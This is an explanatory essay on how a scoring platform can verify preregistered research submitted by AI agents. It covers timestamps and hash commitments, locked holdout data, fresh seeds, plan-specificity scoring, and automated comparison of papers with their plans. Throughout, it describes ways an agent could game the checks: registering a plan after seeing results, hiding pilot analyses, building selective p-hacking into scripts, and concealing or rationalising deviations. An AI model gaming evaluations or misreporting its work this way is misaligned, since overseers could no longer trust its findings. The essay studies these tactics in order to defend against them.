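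Late registration used to be the norm and is still common. *Publication bias in trials registered in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials* found that 52% of 1,970 trials registered in 2007, 2009 and 2011 were registered late. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* reports that the share at German university hospitals fell from 67% of trials that started in 2006 to 25% of those that started in 2018. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 20.2% of registered trials published in gastroenterology and hepatology journals from 2017 to 2021 were registered late. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* reports late registration for 37.8% of 490 trials from early COVID-19 research.

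The delays are often long enough for results to come in. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 146 late-registered trials and found a median delay of 193 days after the first enrolment, with a quarter delayed by at least 538 days. Of the 148 COVID-19 trials classified in *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, 39 were registered late, including 11 after the study was complete. Those 11, about 7% of the 148, are the closest match to PARKing in these figures, although their investigators may not have analysed the data before registering.

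Asking authors doesn't solve the problem. *The BMJ* had an optional question on its submission form about whether the trial was prospectively registered. Of the 72 authors who answered it for a trial that had been registered late, 60 wrongly said yes. Blanco and colleagues suggest some innocent reasons, such as confusing ethical approval with registration. But of 155 trials with registration problems that a journal went on to publish, authors openly acknowledged the problems in only 24.

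Some investigators also changed the dates. In *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, Holst and Carlisle (2024) downloaded every past version of the records for 11,908 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. In 235 trials (2.0%), the investigators registered late and then changed the start date, which made the registration appear to have come first. They made 158 of these changes after the trial had ended. None of the 113 matching publications mentioned the change, and 12 stated that registration had been prospective. Holst and Carlisle have no evidence that the changes were deliberate, but the latest version of the record would mislead a reader in every case.

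A scorer therefore needs two dates, one for the plan and one for the data, and neither should come from the agent. In the label study, the registry can provide the date of the plan, and the survey panel can say when it recruited the first shopper. Even with both dates, outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether researchers who registered late had already analysed their data. *You should brush your teeth better*, a randomised trial of toothbrushing, was registered after its data were collected. The paper openly explains the delay and states that nothing had been analysed by then, which may well be true, but readers cannot verify it.

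### What a timestamp proves

The simplest timestamp is a dated entry in a public registry. If an agent's developer wants to keep the plan private until the paper comes out, the agent can instead publish a hash commitment. This uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint.

1. It writes the plan and generates a long random string, r.
2. It joins the two and computes the fingerprint c = H(plan ‖ r), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
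3. It publishes c, which looks like a meaningless row of characters.
4. After the study, it reveals the plan and r. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with c.

If the agent changes the 60-second cut-off to 90 seconds in the meantime, the fingerprint will no longer match, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The random string keeps the plan secret. Without it, a competitor who guessed that the agent used a standard template could compute the fingerprints of a few likely plans and see which one matched.

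The fingerprint shows whether the plan's text has changed, but its date still needs independent confirmation. *GovernR* (2023), a paper on research data repositories, describes several ways to get this, including printing the fingerprint in a newspaper advertisement or sending it to a trusted timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both with its private key. Gipp, Meuschke and Gernandt (2015), in *Decentralized Trusted Timestamping using the Crypto Currency Bitcoin*, built a free web service that stores fingerprints in Bitcoin's public ledger, so users don't have to trust a single authority.

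Some recent papers on AI agents rely on weaker evidence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) saved its preregistration in its own code repository before generating the outcomes, and says this is weaker than an external registration. The repository for *Layered Mutability* (2026) dates the decision rule to two days before the pilot run. The paper calls its preregistration "self-asserted" and plans to use a public timestamp service for the main study. Whoever runs a repository can choose the dates it shows, so a scorer should give such a record little more weight than the agent's own statement.

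Even a perfect timestamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain time, not that the results were still unknown then. The plan that the agent registered on Monday, after seeing what the 600 shoppers chose, would pass all of these tests. An agent can also register many plans and report only one, and detecting that requires a separate check.

### Twenty analyses of pure noise

Suppose an agent has a dataset in which nothing is related to anything else. It tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If one does, the agent registers that analysis, obtains a valid timestamp, runs the test again and reports a significant result.

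If 1,000 agents did this, about 642 would have a significant result and a matching preregistration. Now suppose each agent has to run its registered test on data released only after it registers. The earlier success was luck, so each test again has a 5% chance of a false positive. About 32 of the 642 registered findings would be significant again.

The new test has a 5% false-positive rate whether the agent tried 20 analyses or 20,000 beforehand, as long as it gets only one attempt at the new test, so the scorer doesn't need a count of the earlier analyses. A significant result also becomes much better evidence. If the new test detects a real effect 80% of the time, a significant result is 16 times as likely for a real effect as for noise. Without the restriction, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even if the agent found a significant result for every real effect.

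This suggests that scorers should spend less effort on proving when the agent wrote the plan and more on controlling when it can get the data.

### Locking the data

A data archive or scoring platform can keep the data until the agent has registered its plan. If the agent needs some data to develop its analysis, the platform can release one part and lock the rest. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) formally describes this split between a search sample and a holdout. The agent writes a series of scripts, learning from each result on the search sample, and chooses one. An evaluator, who controls which data the scripts receive, then judges the chosen script on the holdout.

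Locking part of the data reduces statistical power. If 600 shoppers would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the labels, a test on a locked half would have only about a 51% chance. Data locks are therefore better suited to large datasets, such as administrative records or big surveys, where half the rows are still plenty, than to small experiments. Someone also has to store the data and run the scripts, though for most analyses this should cost little compared with collecting the data.

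The lock fails if the agent can consult the holdout repeatedly, because the holdout then becomes part of the search, as *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* warns. If the agent can try five independent analyses on the holdout, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 23%, and with 20 it is back to 64%. The platform should therefore run each registered analysis once and count the attempts. The lock also fails if there is a copy of the data elsewhere. Because both parts of the data come from the same source, a biased sample or a confounded comparison will look equally convincing in each.

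*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. An agent could ignore this rule, but a laboratory could enforce it by having its scheduling system refuse any job without a registration number.

### Drawing the test after the commitment

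In machine learning and simulation studies, the platform can often create new data on demand, so it can wait to choose the test questions or the random seed until the agent has submitted its final code and plan. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it can determine a model's initial settings and the order of its training examples. If an agent tried 20 seeds and reported only the best result, that result may have been luck, and running the code with new seeds will show whether the advantage persists.

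The compute and time required depend on the experiment. New seeds for a simulation that runs in a minute need almost no compute, but if one training run takes 100 GPU-hours, five new seeds take 500. New test questions take time to write and check. Automation can reduce this work, as *Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) showed by using AI agents to turn 1,000 published papers into research tasks. The median task required 0.4 GPU-hours, 6 CPU-hours and 28 million language-model input tokens. Each task has a visible set of tests, which an agent can use freely, and a held-out set to detect shortcuts and overfitting.

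New seeds don't help if the agent has tuned its method to a fixed set of test questions. New questions help only if the agent has not seen them. Lu and colleagues point out that fixed test sets "age into training data", so a platform has to keep replacing them. An agent that can predict or influence the platform's choice can prepare for it, so the seed should come from a source outside the agent's control, such as a public lottery draw held after the commitment.

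A related method works for studies that use a language model to measure something, for example by sorting thousands of texts into categories. Researchers can rerun an existing model with different prompts until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering the whole procedure, with precise criteria for which future models qualify, and then running it on the first qualifying model released after registration.

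Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans. In the other, models judged on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories, when average intake was no lower on the second day. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted how often a combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. This happened in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. They also preregistered a test of their own, and on the first qualifying model released afterward, 6 of the 7 combinations that had produced a false effect on its predecessor no longer did so.

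The method requires little beyond waiting for a new model. But about a quarter of the false effects carried over, far more than the 5% in the noise example. The texts stay the same, and a leading prompt that biases one model towards an answer will often bias the next one too. Even when the agent could strategically choose its most promising combination, the protocol blocked at least 60% of the false effects. With models from only one company, it blocked at least 50%. A new model is therefore only a partial substitute for new data, and a scorer should give it less credit.

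### Collection by a third party

In studies of people, animals or materials, someone other than the agent can collect the data. Yamada proposed that journals, not researchers, send the registered protocol to an outside laboratory without revealing who wrote it. In the label study, the platform could hire the survey panel, specify the 600 shoppers and the two labels from the registered plan, and receive the answers directly. The panel's records would show when recruitment began, and the agent would see the answers only after registering the plan.

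This is the most expensive check when the study would otherwise have used existing data. Yamada saw funding as the main obstacle and suggested that universities, journals or national funding agencies could contribute. If the agent would have hired a survey panel anyway, the extra cost is mostly for the platform's administration. The method suits surveys, online experiments and standard laboratory measurements, but not work that depends on rare equipment or skills that only one group has.

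If the agent has secretly run the same study before, the official data collection replicates it, and a result that was due to luck will usually disappear. The check fails if there is collusion, for instance because the agent's developer owns the survey company, or if the agent is allowed to order the same study repeatedly and submit only the best outcome.

Collecting new data also doesn't stop the agent from choosing a design because it favours a particular answer. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" and argues that even an ideal preregistration doesn't prevent it. For example, a drug company may know which patients respond best and plan a trial with only those patients. Similarly, the agent could recruit shoppers who are already trying to eat less sugar. It may test them honestly and find a real effect, but the claim could still be false for ordinary shoppers. Checking that the plan came before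 the results can't reveal this, so someone has to judge whether the design fits the claim.

### How registered reports control timing

With a registered report, the first round of review takes place before the data are collected. A second round afterwards checks that the authors followed the plan, as a guide from the University of Hull explains.

The first round of review makes PARKing harder because authors don't know what changes the reviewers will demand. Suppose the agent has secretly finished the label study and submits the plan as if it were new. If the reviewers ask for 900 shoppers instead of 600, or for a third group that sees no sugar label, the finished dataset no longer matches the plan, and the agent has to collect new data or fake them. If they ask only for a clearer introduction, the agent can still use the old data. Yamada expected demanding reviews to reduce the practice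 somewhat, but not to stop researchers who submit many similar plans or choose journals with poor reviewing.

Registered reports slow research down. An agent that can finish a study in a few days would have to wait for two editorial decisions, and reviewers would have to read plans for studies that may never produce anything interesting. Registered reports make most sense when data collection is slow and expensive, because a review then adds little to the total time and cost and can prevent an expensive mistake. They suit quick simulations less well, since the agent can run the whole study before submitting the plan and rerun it after every requested change. A platform can solve this problem by combining the review with another control, such as a seed drawn after acceptance.

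### Public datasets are the hard case

None of these controls works well when the agent plans to analyse an existing public dataset. Suppose that, instead of recruiting shoppers, the agent uses a national diet survey that researchers have downloaded for years. Locking the platform's copy is pointless if the agent can get another. Cutting off its internet access only partly helps, because the underlying language model may have been trained on hundreds of papers about the survey, and perhaps on the data themselves.

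The agent might then "predict" a relationship that exists only by chance in those rows, because earlier papers reported it. This could happen even if the agent never opened the file before registering, so its log would show nothing suspicious. Human researchers who know the literature on a dataset have the same problem, but a reviewer can ask them what they have read, whereas a language model can't give a reliable account of its training data.

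Some public datasets keep growing. If the diet survey comes out every two years, the agent can register its plan before the next release and run the test only on the new participants, though this can mean waiting up to two years. Sometimes the survey's owner has unpublished rows or variables and can run the registered script on them. A platform could also use a dataset that appeared after the model's training ended, provided that the developer documents the cut-off date and the agent had no internet access in the meantime. The cut-off date has to cover any later rounds of training, because those could include the dataset.

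If none of this is possible, the scorer should record the timing as unverified, whatever the registry shows. The analysis may still be correct and useful, and a detailed plan can make it easier to check. But the preregistration shouldn't earn credit for being made before the results were known, because the agent may already have known them.

### Room for pilot studies

One objection to strict locks is that good research needs pilot work. Before the label study, the agent has to find out whether shoppers understand the question and whether 60 seconds is a sensible cut-off. If it must write the full plan before seeing any answers, it may commit to a bad rule and then have to choose between following it and departing from the plan. Vaccaro likewise regards trying out prompts as a legitimate part of designing an experiment. A researcher who tested fifteen versions before registering one has not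 necessarily done anything wrong.

The agent can declare its pilots and run them on separate data. It might recruit 60 shoppers for a pilot, adjust the cut-off, register the plan, and then run the test only on 600 new shoppers. The pilot adds 10% to the number of participants. Thomas and colleagues use the same separation in their protocol, where researchers finalise the procedure on current models and save the confirmatory test for a later model. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses.

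An agent should not lose points for declaring a pilot, or it will learn to hide its pilots. An undeclared pilot does limited damage if the final test runs on locked data, because a pattern that arose by chance in a pilot of 60 shoppers is unlikely to reappear among the next 600.

The objection is stronger when the agent has no data to spare. An agent that studies the only 40 recorded cases of a rare disease can't set half of them aside and still learn much from the rest. It can present the analysis as exploratory, meaning that it generates a hypothesis instead of testing one. The scorer should then mark the timing check as not applicable rather than failed, and wait for new cases before giving the claim credit for a preregistered test.

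## Checking that the plan restricts the analysis and that the paper follows it

A plan can have a genuine early date and still permit almost any analysis. In economics, for example, the American Economic Association's registry lets researchers register a trial without saying how they will analyse the data. The required fields can be completed with little detail, and attaching an analysis plan is optional. About half of the researchers attach one, and nobody vets it.

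Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 articles as preregistered, which meant only that the trial was registered before it ended. Of these, 44 had an analysis plan. They found no sign that preregistration alone reduces p-hacking, but they did find signs that it does when combined with an analysis plan, although the evidence has gaps.

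### Inferring p-hacking from test statistics

Brodeur and colleagues could not observe how these economists analysed their data, so they had to infer p-hacking from the published numbers. They converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. If teaspoon labels cut sugar by 3 grams in the drink-label study, with a standard error of 1.5 grams, z is 2. A result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

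A caliper test compares the number of results in a narrow band just above the significance threshold of 1.96 with the number in an equally narrow band just below it. The two numbers should be about equal if researchers report honestly. If they adjust their analyses until they cross the threshold, there will be too many results just above it and too few just below.

With bands half a unit wide, 3,870 of the statistics were close enough to the significance threshold to count. The share on the significant side was only 2 percentage points lower in preregistered articles than in the others, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449). Among the preregistered articles, however, the share was about 10 points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. Publication bias was also lower with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that a significant result was 2.09 times as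 likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was registered without a plan, and 1.38 times as likely if it was registered with one.

Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory. The difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. More awkwardly, articles with a plan did better than preregistered articles without one, but not significantly better than articles with no preregistration. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that selection into preregistration could explain this. They also warn that the benefit might disappear if journals required plans, and an agent that earns points for plans is in much the same position.

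A platform could run a caliper test on everything an agent submits. In the economics sample, about 12 statistics per article fell close to the threshold, so 33 similar papers would yield about 400. If 60% of those were on the significant side, chance would be unlikely to explain it, even allowing for the tendency of results from the same paper to be correlated. The test requires almost no resources, but it provides little evidence about any single paper, and it misses an agent that keeps p-hacking until z reaches 3.

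### Counting the analyses that a plan permits

Suppose the plan for the label study says only that the agent will test "whether teaspoon labels lead to healthier choices, excluding careless participants". A healthier choice could mean fewer grams of sugar, fewer calories or a sugar-free drink. Careless participants could be those who finish in under 60 seconds or under 90. The plan doesn't mention control variables, so the agent could use none, age, sex, or both. The plan therefore allows 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 analyses.

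If the 24 analyses were independent and the labels had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. The real chance is lower because the analyses reuse the same shoppers, and how much lower depends on how closely their results agree.

In the simplest case, the agent tests the labels twice, after 300 shoppers and again after all 600. Half of the data in the second test come from the first, so the two test results have a correlation of about 0.71, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 8.3%. That chance would be 9.75% if the tests were independent and 5% if they were identical.

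Moving the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds removes only a few more people, and adding age as a control barely changes the estimate in a randomised experiment. Switching the outcome from grams of sugar to sugar-free drinks can change the result much more. If only the choice of outcome mattered, the 24 analyses would be equivalent to three, and the chance of a false positive would be at most about 14%. The true chance under the vague plan is therefore well below 71%, but it could still be two or three times the stated 5%.

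A scorer with the data can measure it:

1. Shuffle the two labels at random among the 600 shoppers, which removes any real effect.
2. Run all 24 analyses and record whether at least one is significant.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of rounds with a significant result estimates the false-positive chance that the plan allows.

This takes 24,000 small tests, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. Shuffling works here because the labels were assigned at random. For an observational study, the scorer would need simulated data that resemble the real data but contain no effect.

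The plan should also state the expected direction of the effect. If it predicts that teaspoon labels reduce sugar, the agent can't present a significant increase as a success, and the upper limit for 24 analyses falls from 71% to 46%.

### Why prose leaves gaps

Even a careful description in words can leave choices open. *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) argues that "narrative preregistrations" do not fully prevent p-hacking, even for very simple statistics such as correlations, unless the plan includes the analysis code.

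Even a plan to run a simple correlation leaves choices open. Suppose the agent registers that it will correlate shoppers' age with the sugar in their drinks. It can still choose between Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only the ranks of the values. It can keep or drop extreme values, and it can leave out people with missing answers or fill the gaps with estimates. These three choices alone allow eight analyses. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 34%, though for analyses this similar it will be far lower.

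Writing the plan as a script forces the agent to define terms like "careless participants", because the script needs a column and a number to exclude them. Before recruiting anyone, the agent can test the script on invented answers from 600 imaginary shoppers, some of whom rushed or left answers blank. If the script stops at a blank answer, the plan lacks a rule for missing data.

The scorer should also run the script on simulated data, because p-hacking can be built into the code. A script could try 24 analyses and print only the one with the lowest p-value, and everyone who ran it would get the same result. On 1,000 simulated datasets without an effect, a script that doesn't select among analyses should produce a significant result about 50 times. If a script produces 300, it is selecting among analyses, and the scorer doesn't have to find the line responsible.

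Registering code adds little work for an agent because the agent will need the script anyway. Readers still need a short description in words, since the code shows which test the agent will run but not which claim the test is meant to support. The real data can also differ from the simulated file in unexpected ways, and the agent may then have to change the script and explain why.

### Scoring specificity

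To make all this a routine check, the scorer can list the decisions that studies of this type require and mark each one as fixed, partly fixed or open. A decision is fixed if the plan allows only one reading, partly fixed if the plan narrows the choice without settling it, and open if the plan doesn't address it. The scorer then counts the reasonable options for each decision and multiplies the counts.

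| Decision | Wording in the vague plan | Mark | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "healthier choices" | Partly fixed | 3 |
| Exclusions | "careless participants" | Partly fixed | 2 |
| Control variables | Not mentioned | Open | 4 |
| Sample size | 600 adults | Fixed | 1 |
| Statistical test | Difference between two averages, 5% level | Fixed | 1 |
| Analyses permitted | | | 24 |

The platform should maintain the list of options for each field, because an agent that supplies its own list can leave out options it might later use. The count is only a rough guide, since one open choice of outcome can distort the result more than ten ways to round a person's age. The shuffling test gives a better measure where it is possible. A plan with a working script that passes the simulation test deserves the highest score for specificity, because it allows only one analysis and leaves no wording to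 dispute.

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, did a similar exercise by hand. They listed 29 decisions in a typical psychology study and scored each plan from 0 to 3 on every decision. A plan scored 0 if it didn't restrict the choice at all, 1 if it restricted it partly, and 2 if it restricted it completely. To score 3, it also had to rule out alternatives explicitly, for instance by saying that the researchers would use "only" a certain method to handle outliers.

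One study compared 53 plans in an open format that gave researchers little guidance with 52 in a structured format that had 26 detailed questions. The structured plans had a median score of 0.81 out of 3, compared with 0.57 for the others, but even the best plan scored only 1.47. The structured format helped most where it included a direct question. It required researchers to state how they would decide whether a result counted as evidence, and only 2% of structured plans left this open, compared with 85% of the others. The share that didn't cover missing data was 29% for structured plans and 81% for the others.

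Scoring took about two hours per plan. Two coders who read the same plan gave the same score for 75% of the decisions, but they agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time. If readers can't agree on what the hypotheses were, a scorer can't tell whether the paper tested all of them. A platform can solve this problem by requiring the agent to number its hypotheses and specify an outcome and a test for each.

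Researchers chose their own format in this study, so those who picked the longer form may already have been more careful. The structured plans also came from a contest that offered $1,000 prizes and whose reviewers checked that every question was answered. The difference in scores therefore reflects the form, the review and the kind of researcher who enters such a contest.

### Do longer plans restrict more?

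The same contest led to a dispute over a later study. Coders in that study rated 300 plans and found those based on the template of AsPredicted, a registry with a short form, less informative than those from the Open Science Framework (OSF). In *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn (2024) pointed out that 85% of the OSF plans had come from the contest, whose organisers had screened them for missing information and let authors revise them. The AsPredicted plans came from ordinary published papers and had no such screening, so the comparison couldn't show which template was better. Simonsohn has a stake in the matter because he helped to design AsPredicted, but that doesn't affect this criticism.

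Simonsohn also disagreed with the study about what makes a good plan. He thought a plan should contain only what helps readers separate planned from unplanned analyses, because hardly anyone reads long documents. His example was the AsPredicted plan with the lowest rating, 8 out of 100. It stated the hypothesis, the outcome, the two conditions, the main analysis and a target of 130 participants, and he summarised all this in 49 words. Those details rule out several common forms of p-hacking, such as dropping a condition or switching the outcome. He conceded that the plan didn't mention exclusions and described the analysis too loosely.

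Much of the disagreement is about how to treat what a plan leaves out. The coders marked plans down for not stating a significance level, while Simonsohn argues that readers can assume a two-sided test at 5% because almost everyone in behavioural science uses one. Bakker and colleagues also recognised that a researcher who doesn't mention outliers may intend to keep them all or to decide later.

A platform can avoid the ambiguity by publishing default rules. Unless the plan states otherwise, the test is two-sided at the 5% level, nobody is excluded, and there are no control variables. A short plan then restricts the agent as much as a long one. Defaults also remove the incentive to pad the plan. An agent can write a 6,000-word plan as easily as a 49-word one, and much of the longer plan may not restrict the analysis.

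Better templates may still help people. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans, has evaluated a proposal to test whether the PRP-QUANT template restricts researchers' choices and makes deviations from the plan less likely. Two coders will score 23 items in each plan. Both researchers who proposed the study have declared interests related to the template.

### Comparing the paper with the plan

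In the *Psychological Science* project, 84% of the preregistered articles deviated from their plans, but reviewers seldom compare a paper with its plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had examined registry information in the previous two years.

The comparison goes through the hypotheses, outcomes, sample size, exclusions and statistical model one at a time. For each, the scorer quotes the relevant passages from the plan and the paper and decides whether they match. If they don't, it searches the paper for an acknowledgement of the change. The label study might look like this:

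| Element | Plan | Paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Teaspoon labels reduce sugar | Teaspoon labels reduce sugar, mainly among people under 30 | Age claim missing from the plan |
| Outcome | Grams of sugar | Grams of sugar | Match |
| Sample size | 600 | 571, because the panel ran out of eligible adults | Disclosed deviation |
| Exclusions | Under 60 seconds | Under 90 seconds | Undisclosed deviation |
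| Model | Difference between averages | Difference adjusted for age | Undisclosed deviation |

The scorer also has to check that everything in the plan appears in the paper. Otherwise the agent could register 50 hypotheses, report only the three that came out significant, and pass because all three are in the plan. If it reports all 50, a reader can apply a stricter significance threshold to each, such as 0.05/50 = 0.001.

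Comparing a paper with its plan reveals little if the plan is vague. Brodeur and colleagues checked the outcome variable behind every estimate in the preregistered articles and found that about a third of the estimates used an outcome that the registration didn't mention. In articles with vague registrations, 74% of estimates used a registered outcome, compared with 68% in articles with specific ones. It is easier to follow a plan to study "health outcomes", which covers almost anything the researchers could measure, than a plan to study cardiac arrests. A score for adherence alone would therefore reward vagueness, so the scorer should check specificity first.

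If the plan contains code, a program can do much of the comparison by listing every line that differs between the registered script and the final one. The list would show the change from 60 to 90 seconds without anyone having to interpret the methods section. The scorer still has to check that the paper describes the same analysis as the final script.

### Finding hypotheses that the plan doesn't contain

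In this comparison, HARKing appears as a hypothesis that is presented as a prediction in the paper but is missing from the plan. The scorer collects every prediction from the title, abstract and introduction and tries to match each to a numbered hypothesis in the plan. They match only if they agree on the outcome, the groups compared, the direction of the effect and any subgroup. The claim about people under 30 fails because the plan does not include age. It would have been acceptable as an exploratory finding if the paper had labeled it that way.

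The direction of a predicted effect is easy to overlook. A plan may say that labels "affect" sugar, while the paper says that the agent predicted a reduction. Bakker and colleagues found that 35% of the structured plans left the direction open. None of the 105 plans scored above 0 for preventing HARKing, because none stated that the researchers would present only the listed hypotheses as confirmatory. Strict scoring partly explains this result, and a platform can make up for the missing statement with a general rule that any hypothesis not in the plan counts as exploratory.

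A 2024 retraction shows how checking a paper against its plan can miss the paper's main claim. Protzko and colleagues published the retracted paper, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Four laboratories developed new findings and then repeated their own and one another's experiments, using large samples, preregistration and openly shared methods. The expected effect was significant in 86% of the replications. The article presented this as evidence that such practices lead to replicable results, and it described its analyses as preregistered.

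The individual experiments were preregistered, but two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, found that the analyses behind the main claim were not. The project had set out to study whether effects shrink as scientists keep repeating an experiment. The journal retracted the article in September 2024. Its editors cited the missing preregistration, a misstatement of what the project was designed to test, outcomes and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. All the authors agreed to the retraction because the article had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but they disputed the editors' other concerns.

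A scorer who compared each experiment with its own plan might have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in the claim that combined the experiments, which no plan covered. Scorers should therefore start with the paper's main claim and look for a plan that included it as a prediction, rather than start with the plans the authors linked.

### How accurate automated comparison is

Comparing a plan with its paper by hand is slow. Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues note in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model* that this work has kept studies of changed outcomes in clinical trials to a few hundred trials each. A platform that receives hundreds of papers from agents needs software to make the comparison.

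RegCheck, the tool that Cummins and colleagues developed, splits the plan and the paper into short passages. The user chooses which elements to compare, such as the primary outcome or the exclusion criteria. For each element, the tool retrieves the most relevant passages from both documents and passes them to a language model, which returns a verdict of deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. Each element gets a separate query so that a mistake about one, such as the hypotheses, can't influence the verdict on another. The report links every verdict to the original wording so that a person can check it quickly.

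Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. Its plan named the average change in a blood-sugar measure as the primary outcome, but the paper reported the share of patients who got below a certain level. The paper also excluded patients whose kidney function was below 45 units, while the plan had set the cutoff at 30. A tired reviewer could easily miss either change. Where the tool couldn't find a planned secondary outcome in the paper, it returned "insufficient evidence" instead of reporting that the outcome had been dropped, since the result might be in a supplement. The example only shows what the tool is meant to do, and Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating its accuracy.

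Scienceverse, a project that builds software for checking papers, has a narrower tool that compares only the planned and actual sample sizes. Differences between the two are among the most common deviations from a plan, though the difference may be a single participant.

Researchers have measured how well language models do one part of the task, which is deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested small, freely available models on 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes that a person had already labelled. This requires recognising, for example, that "glycaemic control" can refer to a particular blood-sugar measure. The best combination, a majority vote of three models, was right 90% of the time.

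That result is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 21% of the pairs matched, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right 79% of the time. The vote recognised 79% of the true matches and wrongly flagged the other 21% as different. About 24% of the pairs it called matches were wrong. It follows that the vote caught about 93% of the mismatches.

Suppose a platform applied a tool with these error rates to 1,000 papers, of which 200 had switched their primary outcome. It would flag 186 of the 200, but also 166 of the other 800, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. Real switches could be harder to detect, because an agent that switches outcomes will probably pick one that sounds similar. A flag from such a tool is therefore a reason to check the paper more closely, but not enough to justify deducting points.

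Stronger models would probably do better. The models in this test had at most 8 billion parameters and were well behind the best current ones, and older specialised models had scored higher on a version of the same data that still contained duplicates. The wording of the instructions also affects the results. When Ajdovec and colleagues told the models to reject partly reported outcomes, one became so strict that it recognised only 33% of the true matches, down from 58%. A platform should therefore test its own tool on pairs with known answers, including deliberately subtle switches, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

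*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a more thorough review. An AI agent carried out preregistered studies, and a model from a different company reviewed each report. The reviewer could read the raw records and had to rerun the analysis and check every sentence. No report passed in fewer than three rounds, partly because some repairs introduced new errors. The paper calls this review "a filter of unknown recall", meaning nobody knows what share of the errors it caught. The errors most likely to remain are those that look right to a language model, and a second model may overlook them for the same reason as the first. People could at least estimate how many errors get through by checking a random sample of the reports that passed.

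### When deviating is the right decision

Brodeur and colleagues list several good reasons to depart from a plan, including participants dropping out, few people joining a programme, and new data or better statistical methods becoming available during a long trial. If the survey panel in the label study accidentally showed some shoppers both labels, the agent should exclude them even though the plan contained no such rule. Penalising every deviation would push the agent to report an analysis it had found to be wrong, or to write plans too loose to break.

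The score should therefore reward disclosure and justification instead of strict adherence. For each deviation, the paper should state what changed, why, and whether the agent had seen the results when it decided. Wherever possible, the paper should also report the result of the original analysis. This is the most useful requirement because it shows whether the deviation affects the conclusion. If the planned test gives a difference of 2.9 grams and the revised test gives 3.1, the change hardly matters. If only the revised test is significant, readers should know that the conclusion depends on the change. With a registered script, running the original analysis usually takes seconds.

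Two recent papers disclose how they departed from their plans. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors by language models, lists nine deviations from its registration. For example, two raters were supposed to score every answer, but each scored half, with 600 answers scored by both. The list also includes the use of data from a second round of collection and the recoding of 247 labels by the researchers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) aimed for 60 papers in each of five fields and explains that it fell short in four because fewer than 60 papers met the criteria. It keeps smaller changes in a timestamped register that readers can get on request. An agent should submit such a register with the paper so that the scorer doesn't have to ask for it.

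Brodeur and colleagues were similarly open about their own study of preregistration. They expected more than 400 articles and ended up with 314. They wrote their plan after collecting the test statistics but, they say, before analysing them. Because they can't prove that the plan came before the analysis, they advise readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

Agents can abuse disclosure too. Language models are good at writing persuasive reasons, so an agent could register a strict plan, ignore it, and justify every change. The scorer should therefore give more weight to reasons it can verify. The panel's records will show whether it ran out of eligible adults after 571 interviews, but nobody can check a statement that age "seemed theoretically important". A finding that depends on an unplanned choice can stay in the paper without penalty, but the scorer should treat it as exploratory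 and give it no credit as a preregistered test.

An undisclosed deviation should lower the score more than a disclosed one, or the agent gains by not reporting deviations. Some will be honest mistakes, and Cummins and colleagues suggest that some authors don't know they have departed from their plans. The platform can let the agent compare the paper with the plan before submitting and correct the paper. After that, the agent has little excuse for leaving out a change from 60 to 90 seconds.

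## Running the code and comparing its output with the reported numbers

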